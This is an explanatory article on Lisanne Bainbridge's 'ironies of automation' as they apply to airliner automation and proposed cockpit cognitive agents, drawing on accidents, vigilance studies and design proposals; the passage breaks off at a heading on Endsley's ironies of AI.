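# Bainbridge's ironies of automation and cognitive agents in aircraft

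## Flight-deck automation and cognitive agents

An irony of automation occurs when automating a task has the opposite effect to the one the designer intended, such as making the job harder for the person it was meant to relieve. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described several such ironies in 1983. Airliners are a natural place to look for them, because their automation is long established and their pilots remain responsible for the flight. Newer software would do more than steer the aircraft. It would also assess a situation, make a plan, and either advise the pilots or act. Whether this software would lead to the same ironies depends a good deal on how crews and machines already share the work of flying.

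### The two pilots

An airline crew divides its work between a pilot flying and a pilot monitoring, as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes in *AC 120-71B* (2017), its guidance to airlines on cockpit procedures. The pilot flying manages the flight path and the aircraft's energy, roughly its speed and height combined. The pilot monitoring checks both, tracks air traffic control's instructions and the state of the aircraft's systems, and calls out any deviation. If the callouts don't work, the pilot monitoring takes control. In the FAA's example, the aircraft is slightly too high on its final approach and the pilot flying does not respond to two successive challenges. The pilot monitoring then announces the change of control and breaks off the landing.

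In its 2022 guidance, *Flightpath Management*, the FAA treats the pilot flying as controlling the aircraft whether or not the automatic systems are on. The pilot monitoring should handle other work, such as messages to the company, as far as possible. Both pilots should know the current and desired flight paths and be able to fly the aircraft by hand. The pilots are therefore the operators of the automation, responsible for it while it runs. They also keep the residual tasks, which a designer could not automate or chose not to, including watching the automation.

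### Conventional automation

Conventional automation follows fixed rules towards set targets. On an airliner the main examples are the autopilot, the flight management computer and flight-envelope protection.

The autopilot operates the controls after the pilot selects a target, such as a heading, an altitude or a rate of climb, and engages the matching function. The FAA's handbook chapter *Automated Flight Control*, written for pilots of light aircraft, gives the example of a turn to a heading of 270 degrees. The system reads the present heading and bank angle, determines the direction and size of the turn, and chooses a bank angle, usually 30 degrees or less. Electric actuators then move the control surfaces. Altitude hold works in a similar way with air pressure as the target, and the FAA says the autopilot will keep to the selected altitude "until fuel starvation". Because the autopilot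 also follows unsafe targets, it can fly the aircraft into a stall if the pilot commands a climb that the engine cannot sustain.

An accident in February 1985 showed how automation can hide trouble from a crew. Javaux, Masson and De Keyser (1994) describe it in *Beware of Agents when Flying Aircraft*. A China Airlines Boeing 747SP lost power on one engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held altitude while the aircraft slowed, and countered the uneven thrust with the roll controls alone because it did not use the rudder. When the captain disengaged it, the aircraft rolled and dived, and did not return to stable flight until 9,500 feet. US investigators cited the captain's failure to monitor the instruments as part of the probable cause, and noted that the autopilot had masked the approaching loss of control. Javaux and colleagues put more weight on the design, which gave the crew too little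 information about what the automation was doing.

The flight management computer does much of the navigation that pilots used to do with paper and pencil. According to Boy's *Human-Centered Automation*, the system stores routes that the pilot can recall and adapt to the day's conditions. It computes a profile of heights and speeds for the flight and continually tracks the aircraft's position. It also determines each successive target and passes it to the autopilot, which calculates how to reach it. The crew still chooses the destination.

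Flight-envelope protection limits what the controls can make the aircraft do. In older aircraft the pilot feels the air's resistance through mechanical controls, but, as SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* notes, nothing in those controls prevents a stall or excessive speed. Fly-by-wire aircraft send the pilot's commands through computers, which can stop the aircraft from exceeding a limit. Airbus' *Flight envelope protection* (2023) lists the limits on the company's airliners: the angle at which the wing meets the air, speed, pitch, bank, and the load on the structure. A further protection adds thrust when the aircraft's energy runs low. Boeing's fly-by-wire aircraft, by contrast, warn the pilot and resist as a limit approaches but still let the pilot exceed it, according to the trade magazine Airways.

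Airbus reports 89% fewer loss-of-control accidents for the latest generation of airliners with such protection. That figure compares generations of aircraft that differ in many other ways, so it cannot isolate the effect of the protection. The protections keep working after any single system failure, but some combinations of failures remove part or all of them, and pilots must be able to control the aircraft without them. This matters for Bainbridge's argument because the crew must then fly the unprotected aircraft when several other things have already gone wrong.

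### Modes and situation awareness

A mode is a setting that determines which target the automation follows and how. Boy counts at least five modes just for changing altitude. A display called the flight mode annunciator shows which modes are active and which are armed, meaning they will take effect once some condition holds. For example, an armed altitude mode replaces a climb mode as the aircraft reaches the selected height. Javaux and colleagues list the automation's ability to change mode without an explicit command from the pilots among the difficulties of modern cockpits. A pilot can therefore be wrong about the active mode after selecting the wrong one or missing a later change.

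The standard example of the first mistake is the crash of an Air Inter Airbus A320 near Strasbourg on 20 January 1992, which the FAA recounts in *Airbus A320-111*. The crew was approaching at night with the autopilot engaged, and the captain had briefed a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The aircraft instead descended at 3,300 feet per minute. One button switched the autopilot between an angle mode and a vertical speed mode, and the same small window displayed the target for both. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3", and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33".

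The difference on the display was a decimal point and the name of the mode beside the number. At a ground speed of 140 knots, the intended 3.3-degree path would have lost about 800 feet per minute, but the aircraft was sinking roughly four times as fast. It hit a mountain about 45 seconds after the descent began, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard.

The investigators thought the pilots had very probably mixed up the mode or its target, but did not prove it. They considered a fault in the control panel very unlikely. They also found that the two pilots, who had never flown together, communicated poorly, left out required callouts, and both concentrated on lining up with the runway while neglecting the descent. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system. After the accident, two zeros were added to the vertical speed display, so that the same selection would read "-3300".

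The crew lacked situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. If the investigators' main hypothesis is right, the pilots could see the number but mistook it for something else, so they expected a normal descent. Boy quotes the psychologist Christopher Wickens, who says pilots typically ask what advanced automation did, why it did it, and what it will do next. The last two questions concern understanding and anticipation. The FAA advises crews to keep "mentally flying the aircraft" while the autopilot is engaged, and to check the mode display after every distraction.

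### What makes an agent cognitive

A cognitive agent is software that interprets a situation, relates it to goals, and proposes or carries out a plan. It takes in data such as system status, fuel, position and weather, and interprets them, for instance by working out what a fault means for the rest of the flight. It then looks for a course of action that still meets the flight's goals, and either advises the crew or acts through the aircraft's other systems. It repeats this cycle as new data arrive.

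Suppose a hydraulic failure during cruise weakens the brakes. An autopilot set to hold 35,000 feet will continue to do so, because its target has not changed. A cognitive agent would work out that the aircraft now needs more distance to land and that the wet runway at the destination is too short. It would compare the airports within range and propose an alternate with a longer runway. With the crew's consent, it might also load the new route into the flight management computer. The pilots would then have to judge a plan instead of composing one, which includes noticing anything the agent left out.

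Engineers who build such systems make much the same distinction. A research group at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich argues in *Operator/Pilot Assistance* that conventional automation can overload a crew because it leaves people with the most demanding mental work: understanding the situation, deciding, and planning. Conventional aids support one function, while the group's assistants are meant to support the goal of the whole mission. Putzer and Onken (2003) call this approach cognitive automation and present it as an extension of conventional automation. The software follows a model of how people process knowledge, builds a comprehensive internal representation, and should act in ways that are transparent to the crew and consistent with its goals.

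In aviation, "agent" has a wider meaning than "cognitive agent". Javaux and colleagues applied the word to any automated resource whose sequence of actions depends on conditions that arise during the sequence. By this definition, a flight management computer is an agent, and so is a simple attitude stabiliser, but a seat-belt sign that lights up at the flick of a switch is only a function. They also observed that the automation of 1994 had no explicit representation of the pilots' intentions or strategy. A cognitive agent needs some representation of these because it cannot otherwise tell a mistake from a change of plan.

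The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI by its relation to the human user. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) gives four levels:

| Level | What the AI does | What the human user does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: non-decisional information automation | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Has no direct interaction with it |
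| 1: augmentation and assistance | Supports the gathering and analysis of information, or decision-making | Decides and acts |
| 2: cooperation or collaboration | Decides or acts automatically | Oversees the AI |
| 3: advanced automation | Carries out operations automatically | Intervenes little or not at all in real time |

An agent that only proposes the alternate airport is at level 1. If it diverted the aircraft itself under the pilots' oversight, it would be at level 2. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that extends to level 3, where the human may be remote or absent.

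### Kinds of agent and their status in late 2026

Airlines use conventional automation every day. AI assistance for aircrew is at an earlier stage, although research on it goes back about four decades. In September 2026, EASA described such assistance as "being explored" and expected near-term uses of AI in aviation to be incremental.

The cockpit assistants built for research and demonstration in the 1980s and 1990s relied largely on knowledge and rules that their designers wrote in advance. The US military's Pilot's Associate programme was an early example. The US Army followed with the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, which it planned to demonstrate in flight in an attack and scout helicopter. Miller's *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* describes the part that managed the cockpit displays. It estimated what the crew was trying to do, then selected display pages, removed clutter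 and allocated tasks to suit. In Germany, engineers developed the prototypes CASSY and CAMA. *The Cognitive Cockpit Assistant Systems CASSY/CAMA* reports extensive simulator tests of both, and flights with CASSY on a research aircraft operated by DLR, the German aerospace centre.

Later assistants adapt to the crew's workload. They track where the pilots look, which controls they use and what they say, and infer from this what the crew is doing and how busy it is. The assistant then adjusts how much it helps, from pointing out a neglected task to taking it over. These systems too are still in research, and have been tested with pilots in helicopter simulators.

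Machine-learned perception is closer to the market. A program learns from example images to recognise objects such as other aircraft, without a designer writing a rule for each. In September 2026, Siff identified more than a dozen companies with AI products for aviation in *AI Comes to the Cockpit*, a survey for the magazine *FLYING*, and reported that some products for private and light aircraft were already on the market. PlaneDNA analyses maintenance records, which is not a cockpit task. Daedalean's PilotEye uses vision to detect hazards and help avoid collisions, which covers the sensing part of an agent's cycle and some of the interpreting. Merlin Pilot is the closest of the three to a full agent. Its first application is a virtual safety pilot, and autonomous flight is a later aim. Being on the market does not mean that a regulator has approved a product, so PilotEye and Merlin Pilot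 are best counted as on trial until an approval is on record.

Language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to generate text, could in principle process a failure message, search the manuals and describe a plan in plain language. Their use by crews in flight is still a research subject. EASA listed them among the emerging technologies for discussion at its AI conference in Cologne in September 2026.

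## Bainbridge's argument of 1983

Bainbridge (1983) asks what happens to the operator when a machine takes over most of the job, and what might help. Her five-page paper, *Ironies of Automation*, appeared in the control-engineering journal Automatica. She draws on thirty earlier works and reports no experiment of her own.

In 1979, operators' errors contributed to an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in the United States, and managers, designers and regulators called for taking people out of such systems altogether. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute with the same main title as Bainbridge's paper, Strauch counts her among the researchers who explained why that would make things worse. He notes that Google Scholar listed 1,800 works citing her paper by November 2016. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applied her idea to human factors' own methods for managing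 human variability.

Bainbridge distinguishes between an irony, where the result is the opposite of what one might expect, and a paradox, a statement that seems absurd but may be well founded. Her main example of a paradox is that automating a process gives the operator a task that only someone already controlling the process could do.

Bainbridge writes about the process industries, where plants run continuously or in batches and operators watch them from a control room. A plant may run and shut down automatically but need manual control for start-up and for anything abnormal. Most of the paper concerns systems like this, where the machine handles normal conditions and a person takes over when they end. The paper also takes examples from flight decks.

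### The designer's mistakes and leftovers

A designer who sees operators as unreliable and inefficient will want to remove them from the system. Bainbridge finds two ironies in this attitude. The first is that designers make mistakes too, and these can become a major source of trouble once the system is running. The second is that the designer still leaves the operator with the tasks nobody could work out how to automate.

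*Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980), Bainbridge's main source on aviation, describes an accident that shows how a safety device can cause the error it was meant to prevent. The Nord 262, a twin-engine propeller aircraft, had a device that sensed a loss of engine power on take-off and feathered the propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the air to reduce drag. The device was supposed to keep a hurried crew from shutting down the wrong engine. Shortly after one aircraft left Los Angeles, a broken hydraulic hose triggered the device on the right engine, which had lost no power. The crew then shut down the left engine, which was also working, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific with loss of life.

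People could reasonably disagree about whether the design, the hose or the crew was to blame. Bainbridge gives such disagreement as one reason why figures on designer error are hard to interpret. Another is that people report some types of error more readily than others. Those who had collected such data were reluctant to publish them, so she asserts that designer error is a major problem but cannot say how large it is.

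"Ironies of Automation" is mostly about the tasks that automation leaves to the human operator. These tasks can be an arbitrary collection, because the designer leaves the operator whatever the machine cannot do, and may give little thought to supporting the operator in doing it. They may also become harder, because automation takes away the easy parts of the job, where the operator learns things that help with the difficult parts.

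### Taking over

The operator of an automated plant has to check that the automation is working and, if it is not, take over or call someone more experienced. Bainbridge first discusses taking over, which requires manual skill to steady the process and mental skill to find the fault.

Bainbridge cites studies of operators moving a process from one steady level to another. Experienced operators made very few adjustments, and the process moved smoothly to its new level. With inexperienced operators, it swung back and forth around the target. The difference lies partly in knowing how strongly to act and when, and Bainbridge says this knowledge in particular fades without use. An experienced operator who has spent a long time watching an automated process may therefore have become an inexperienced one.

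The loss of skill then makes the fault harder to understand. An expert can act on a prediction of what the process will do, while an operator who is out of practice has to act and wait for the result. If the response looks odd, the plant may be faulty or the operator may have misjudged the last adjustment. Correcting those misjudgements adds work. Since something has probably gone wrong already, the process may also need unusual handling. The operator therefore needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but is likely to have neither.

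Airlines had seen signs of this by 1980. Wiener and Curry report that trainers noticed losses of skill in pilots who used automatic equipment extensively, such as copilots of highly automated wide-body jets who moved to older aircraft as captains. One training manager described good first officers who had become inactive or complacent after only eight or nine months on the L-1011, an automated wide-body. He or she said the airline had doubled part of their training. But no accident or incident report had yet listed lost flying skill as a contributing factor.

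An operator needs long-term knowledge of how the process behaves to find a fault and to work out a new strategy in an unfamiliar situation. Bainbridge argues that mostly monitoring a machine makes this knowledge harder to retrieve and develop. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and she gives the example of a subject the reader once passed an exam in and has ignored since. They also develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked. Classroom theory without practical exercises gives people little they can understand or remember.

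She also worries that the people who first monitor an automated plant, often its former manual operators, rely on skills that later recruits cannot be expected to have. If she is right, a plant could perform well while these operators remain and worse after they retire, even if the machinery stays the same.

A laboratory study that she does not cite gives this some support. Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, had eighteen people either control or monitor a moving display and report when the system's behaviour changed. Those in control noticed changes faster and more accurately. Practice at controlling also made people better at monitoring later, but practice at monitoring did not help them detect changes while controlling. Because the task was simple tracking, the study is better evidence for the direction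 of the effect than for its size in a control room or cockpit.

An operator who takes over also needs to know what the process is doing now. Bainbridge calls this knowledge working storage. It consists mainly of predictions and decisions that will be useful later, such as when a temperature will settle and what to do if it does not, and includes few raw readings. It takes time to build, so manual operators would sometimes come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has been out of the control loop and must act quickly has to decide with very little information. A pilot has the added difficulty that the aircraft keeps moving in the meantime.

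### Watching and judging the machine

Bainbridge argues that monitoring is harder than it may look, partly on the basis of research on vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare events. She cites the psychologist Norman Mackworth for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

Mackworth wanted to find the best shift length for airborne radar operators. Shalev describes Mackworth's test in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step each second, and reported when it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes. They missed many more skips after the first half hour, and their performance stayed low, but a half-hour break restored it.

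From this, Bainbridge concludes that monitoring for unlikely abnormalities is "humanly impossible", which is a stronger claim than the data support. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports early results from three laboratories. In one, people detected nearly 85% of signals at the start and about 75% at the end. In the other two, they began at around 70% and finished slightly above 50%. Performance clearly declined, but people still detected more than half of the signals. Her practical advice still holds, because a plant cannot rely on someone who misses a quarter to a half of the warning signs.

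That advice is to use an automatic alarm to detect problems. But then someone has to notice when the alarm itself fails, and operators will not watch it carefully after it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them write down readings does not guarantee that they pay attention, since people can copy numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge also argues that an operator who has to judge the computer's decisions has been given "an impossible task". If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, using more factors and more precise criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if the designer chose the computer because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions, the operator has no sound basis for overruling it.

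The conclusion holds only where judging a decision is about as hard as making it. A pilot who could not compare ten airports in a minute can still see that the runway at the computer's proposed airport is too short, but would find it much harder to see that another airport would have been better.

### Skill, status and the job that remains

Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She uses this example to show that skill matters to people. Skilled operators know they can take over adequately. Without that skill, the job is very boring but very responsible, and operators have no chance to gain or keep the abilities they need to handle that responsibility.

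Skill also gives workers status, both at work and outside it. Operators whose job has been reduced to monitoring may insist on high pay as the last sign of a status that the work no longer justifies, and this produces odd differences in pay.

She also cites a preliminary survey of control systems. Operators reported less stress and better health when the process was complex but controllable and the information about it was coherent. They reported more stress and worse health when the process changed fast and they often had to take actions that the interface did not directly allow. These correlations cannot show that the control system caused the difference. But they suggest that a well-designed automatic system need not make the job miserable, since controllability was associated with better health under both manual and automatic control.

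### How rarely a pilot would take over

Reliable automation gives its operator little practice at taking over. If, for illustration, one flight in 10,000 has a failure that requires takeover, a pilot who makes 400 flights a year would face such a failure once every 25 years on average.

10,000 flights ÷ 400 flights a year = 25 years

A pilot would meet such a failure once every 25 years on average, though some would meet two or more in that time and many would meet none. If failures occur independently, the chance of making 10,000 flights without one is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. The table shows the effect of making the system ten times as reliable.

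| | One failure in 10,000 flights | One failure in 100,000 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Average interval for one pilot | 25 years | 250 years |
| Chance that a pilot meets none in 25 years | 37% | 90% |
| Average interval for an airline with 1,000 flights a day | 10 days | 100 days |

The airline still has several failures a year, but hardly any of its pilots will have handled one before. If a flight lasts two hours, 10,000 flights take 20,000 hours. Participants in Mackworth's vigilance test had 36 signals in one hour, so the test cannot measure how well people watch for something this rare.

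Automation can make the operator's remaining job much harder and still improve safety overall if it makes takeovers rare enough. Suppose that in a million flights the less reliable system leads to 100 takeovers, and crews mishandle 5% of them, or five. With the better system there would be ten takeovers, and crews would have to mishandle half of them to produce the same number of bad outcomes.

US rules require a "major" failure in an airliner to be "remote". The FAA counts a failure as major if it would reduce the aircraft's capability or the crew's ability to cope with adverse conditions, so the failures that test a crew are among those that designers must make rare. The FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines a remote failure as one that most individual aircraft should never have, though it may happen several times across a number of them.

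Bainbridge calls it "perhaps the final irony" that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training their operators. Operators who deal with frequent alarms learn to handle the process as part of their normal work, but when alarms are rare, they have to get that experience some other way.

### Remedies and their drawbacks

Bainbridge offers a remedy for most of the difficulties and then usually explains what is wrong with it.

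For monitoring, Bainbridge recommends alarms, and if necessary alarms on the alarms. Operators of a large plant need them to find the right place quickly, but a mass of flashing red lights confuses people. Airliners already had this problem. Wiener and Curry count 188 warnings and cautions on the Boeing 707 and 455 on the later 747. They also describe a DC-9 at Denver whose stall warning went off falsely just before lift-off. The aircraft's speed and attitude looked normal, but the crew abandoned the take-off and ran off the end of the runway. Wiener and Curry say that a system that filtered out false alarms and ranked the rest would help, but that its logic might be too complicated for the crew to check.

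Displays can show the target value next to the actual one. Bainbridge objects that operators will not watch such a display if the computer rarely fails, and that a computer that can work out the correct values could do the comparison itself. Operators who are used to computer-generated displays may also be in serious trouble if the displays disappear in an emergency. She therefore favours directly wired instruments for the main information, with software displays for the detail.

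She also wants automation to fail obviously. Automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, as the autopilot of the China Airlines 747 did in 1985. Engineers often list gradual decline under strain as an advantage of people over machines, but she warns them against copying it in automation. Wiener and Curry describe two cases that show why. The autopilot of a Boeing 707 cruising at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic disengaged so unobtrusively that the aircraft lost 30,000 feet before the crew recovered. In 1972 the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami were busy with a landing-gear light and did not notice that their autopilot had disengaged. They flew into the ground even though an altitude alert had sounded.

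Bainbridge says that if operators have to monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer must make them by methods and at a speed that the operators can follow, even if that is technically less efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace the reasoning back to where the disagreement began. She rejects adding artificial failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system.

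The remedy for a slow takeover depends on how much time there is:

- Where shutdown is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. An aircraft in the air is her example of a process that someone or something has to stabilise instead.
- Where the process can safely wait for several minutes, the operator has time to work out what is happening and can shut it down by hand.
- Where there is less time, operators can use responses they have practised until they no longer have to think about them. They need frequent practice on a realistic simulator, and the trainers need to be sure that they have covered every category of failure.
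- Where a failure develops within a few seconds, only a reliable automatic response will do, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

The "automatic response" Bainbridge describes here is fairly clearly a machine's, since she is discussing failures too fast for a person and goes on to talk about investment. Strauch takes it to mean a trained reflex in the operator.

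Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift to preserve their skill. "If this suggestion is laughable", she writes, operators must have a simulator. A very simple one can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic one. Wiener and Curry noticed that many pilots were already practising by hand, regularly turning off the autopilot to keep up their flying skills.

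No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training for such faults has to teach general strategies for solving problems with the information available. Written procedures cannot cover every possibility either, so the employer relies on the operator to fill the gaps. Bainbridge finds it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

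### Computers that advise

The last main part of the paper concerns collaboration between people and computers, and already covers much of what an advisory agent would do. Bainbridge expected people to remain involved in automated systems because automating some operations costs more than the product justifies, and because the public will not accept certain risks without a person in charge. She therefore looks at how a computer might support human decisions by giving advice, catching errors, adapting its displays or taking over some of the work.

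Bainbridge lists four subjects on which a computer can advise: the cause of a problem, its relative importance, the possible actions, and how to carry them out. The agent in the earlier example of a hydraulic failure would advise on all four. Wiener and Curry had discussed almost the same case in 1980. They imagined equipment that would help a captain choose an alternate airport based on weather, runway length, fuel cost and terrain. They expected the captain to keep the decision, and asked whether the equipment should just list the options or also recommend one.

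Bainbridge argues that people who follow advice react more slowly than people who generate the actions themselves, and that their actions fit together less well. They also get no practice in being "intelligent". A pilot who always receives a finished plan will be less able to make one when the agent cannot supply it. If the operator only carries out the computer's instructions, a machine could do the job more reliably.

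Bainbridge generally prefers to catch errors by checking the effects of an action rather than the sequence of steps, because there may be more than one good way to reach the same result. She also reports a proposal by the engineer William Rouse to track operators' eye movements to detect when they are neglecting part of the instrument panel. Some of the experimental cockpit assistants described earlier do something similar.

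Rouse also suggested that a computer could recognise how an operator is thinking and change the display to suit. The idea builds on the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen's distinction between practised reactions, the use of known rules, and reasoning from an understanding of the process. Bainbridge points out that Rouse does not explain how the computer would tell which of these the operator was using. Nobody knew how confusing operators would find displays that changed without their control, and people need time to switch activity even when they choose to. Showing only what is relevant to normal running can also hide the start of something abnormal. She also speculates that a display that is very easy to take in might teach the operator little, since people remember information better when they have had to think about its meaning.

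The workload studies Bainbridge cites had mixed results. In one, pilots using an autopilot reported planning in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but in more depth when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because they were free to think. In another, the computer took over decisions when one other task was waiting if the person was controlling by hand, and when three were waiting if an autopilot was on.

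Computer help works only if people know which tasks the computer is handling and how. Bainbridge considers this help most useful when workload is high, but she quotes an earlier finding that people let a computer do most of the work when the load was light and overrode it much more often when the load was heavy.

One of Bainbridge's objections is out of date. Estimating an operator's workload in real time strained the computers of the day, but she remarked that technology tends to overcome such limits, and it since has. Most of her other objections concern human memory, attention and practice, which faster computers do not change. She concludes that solving these problems may take even more technical ingenuity than conventional automation did.

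### The evidence she had

Bainbridge's evidence is sometimes weaker than her reasoning. She had no published figures on designer error. Her claim that former experts become novices rests on comparisons between experienced and inexperienced operators, although the best test would follow the same people through years of monitoring. She also relies on a symposium talk for a study in which computer help made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

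One of Bainbridge's sources also complicates the case against monitoring. She reports that *Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures* (Ephrath and Young, 1981) found manual control better when people had a single quantity to control, but that performance in a complex cockpit simulation was better with an autopilot.

The cockpit result also concerns the detection of failures, which is more than her summary suggests. Ephrath and Curry (1977) gave an earlier account of the work in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*. Fifteen professional pilots made simulated landings in no visibility. The autopilot controlled the aircraft's sideways path, its vertical path, both or neither, and on some approaches one of these controls failed. Pilots noticed a failure significantly faster when the autopilot was controlling the affected path than when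 they were flying it by hand. Their workload was lowest when they only monitored. Gawron (2019) reports in *Is Something Wrong?*, a review of research on failure detection, that the only failures the pilots missed altogether were in a path they were controlling themselves.

Kessel and Wickens found the reverse with their tracking display. Rouse proposed an explanation in 1981, in an article that Bainbridge cites on other points. Controlling a system helps people notice a failure if it gives them useful cues and leaves them enough attention to use those cues. Otherwise it adds work. Someone with a single tracking task has enough attention left to notice that the controls respond differently, but a pilot landing by hand in gusty wind may be too busy. Gawron finds this explanation plausible, but describes the research as sparse and contradictory.

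The cockpit experiment shows that an autopilot can help a busy pilot notice a fault, but it cannot show what happens to a pilot who has watched a reliable system for years, which was Bainbridge's concern. An approach lasts only minutes, and pilots who had already met failures on earlier approaches had reason to expect more.

### Six predictions

Six predictions follow from Bainbridge's argument, though she did not list them herself. They apply to a cognitive agent as well as to an autopilot, and some could hold for a given system while others do not.

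1. Errors in design will cause some of the failures that operators have to deal with. Every complex system will supply an example, so the useful comparison is between the harm these errors cause and the harm from the operator errors that automation prevents.
2. The residual tasks will be harder than the same tasks were before automation. Operators who take over during an abnormal event should do worse than equally trained people who were in control all along.
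3. Operators will lose skills that they no longer use, both in manual control and in diagnosis and planning. The best test measures the same people repeatedly. If occasional practice is enough to keep them at standard, the problem is real but cheap to solve.
4. Operators will monitor poorly, and will miss more failures as failures become rarer. The cockpit experiment of Ephrath and Curry counts against a simple version of this, at least when the pilot is busy and failures are fairly frequent.
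5. Operators will be unable to judge the machine's decisions in the cases where it was supposed to be better than they are. They should accept many of its bad proposals or reject many of its good ones. If they can reliably tell the two apart in the time available, the prediction fails.
6. More reliable automation will require more training for its operators, if they are to stay equally good at taking over. It would count against this if operators of a very reliable system kept up that standard with the same training as before, or less.

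## Why an intelligent agent might escape the ironies, and why it might not

Some researchers think a more intelligent machine would avoid Bainbridge's ironies, because it could keep the crew informed, share their goals or leave them nothing to take over. Others expect the intelligence itself to cause new problems.

### Feedback and half-intelligent automation

In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman agreed with the usual list of problems but blamed them on poor feedback rather than too much automation, the usual diagnosis. He thought the automation of the time had an "intermediate" level of intelligence. It could take over work that people used to do, but it could not handle every abnormality, and it did not keep people informed as a colleague would. He thought designers should make it either less intelligent or more intelligent.

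He asks the reader to imagine a captain who hands control to the autopilot, and another who hands it to a first officer flying by hand. To the captain, the flying is automated in both cases. If an engine slowly loses power, the autopilot compensates silently. The first officer would probably remark that the aircraft needed more and more correction, and wonder why. That would be enough to start the others looking for the cause.

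In 1987 an airline captain reported a fuel leak that went much like this. Shortly after the aircraft levelled off at 35,000 feet, the second officer noticed that the number 3 tank was losing fuel, although all three engines were drawing from number 2. The captain sent the second officer to look at the wing from the cabin, and then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. The autopilot had been holding the aircraft level against a growing fuel imbalance, which reached about 2,000 pounds.

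Anyone in the cockpit could have seen the turned wheel earlier, but nobody noticed it until the second officer mentioned the fuel. Norman took part in an informal repeat of the incident in a NASA simulator, where the second officer also missed the wheel despite having read the report. He concluded that something has to draw attention to information, because making it available is not enough. More alarms would not do this well, because crews already had too many and an alarm with a single fixed threshold is unreliable. He suspected that designers left out better feedback partly because the automation works without it.

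Norman uses another example to show that people can fall out of the loop without any automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated. The first officer made nearly all the required callouts and got no answer, but the captain, who was also president of the airline, rarely answered callouts anyway. In an earlier United Airlines simulator study, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. The crash also weakens Norman's thought experiment, because it shows that a human copilot may see the problem and still not prevent the accident.

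Norman's remedy mainly helps with awareness. A pilot who gets regular updates from the autopilot still gets no practice at flying, so lost skill would remain a problem. Norman also recognised that it is easy to program a warning for one known fault, such as a fuel imbalance, and much harder to build a machine that can recognise faults it was not programmed for. That would need some understanding of how the aircraft's systems fit together. Nobody knew how to provide this in 1989, and a cognitive agent is an attempt to do so.

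### Sharing the crew's goals

The Munich researchers who developed cognitive automation wanted the machine to work like a crew member. *The Crew Assistant Military Aircraft CAMA* describes the ideal as an "electronic crewmember" with human-like cognitive abilities but without all the human deficiencies. The 2000 paper also lists inadequate feedback among the typical causes of mishaps, as Norman did. In *System-Ergonomic Design of Cognitive Automation*, Onken and Schulte offer guidelines for designing the whole work system, including the human operator, based on the same approach.

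The theory gives the machine two roles. It can carry out a supporting task largely by itself, or it can assist the operator with the overall aim of the work. An assistant needs information about that aim, the current situation and what the crew is doing. It can then detect a task that nobody is attending to, avoid duplicating work, and help when someone has too much to do. Suppose both pilots are absorbed in a hydraulic failure while the fuel they need to reach their alternate airport runs down. The assistant would alert them to the fuel problem but leave the decision to them, which would keep them in the loop.

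Schulte, Meitinger and Onken (2009) apply the idea to a crew that controls several uncrewed aircraft while flying its own. They regard simply making those aircraft autonomous as a superficial answer. The system also needs enough cognition to help the crew coordinate them.

This case for escape depends on the assistant correctly inferring the crew's intentions. If it mistakes a deliberate change of plan for an error, it adds a false warning when the crew is busy. If it is usually right, the pilots may stop checking for neglected tasks themselves, and Bainbridge's monitoring problem then applies to the assistant.

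### Leaving nothing to take over

Norman noted that automation able to handle every situation would not need an operator, so it would not have to give one feedback. In *To automate or not to automate*, Young and Stanton (2023) turn this into a design rule, the "cliff-edge" principle. Designers should keep people in control of a complex task until a machine can do all of it with perfect reliability, and then automate it completely. Partial automation causes problems because people come to rely on a machine that cannot do the whole task without them.

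Until then, Young and Stanton would use the technology to inform people. For example, a car could use its adaptive cruise control sensors to show the driver how close the car in front is, while the driver keeps control of the speed. A cockpit agent designed on the same principle would show the stopping distance at each airport within range but would not choose the airport.

They acknowledge that the rule has a drawback. Imperfect automation may still cause fewer accidents than people do, in which case holding it back until it is perfect would lead to more deaths. Nobody requires pilots to be perfectly reliable either. Full automation would also leave the designer's mistakes in the system, and if someone on the ground had to step in when it failed, the task of taking over would just have moved to that person.

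### Endsley's five ironies of artificial intelligence

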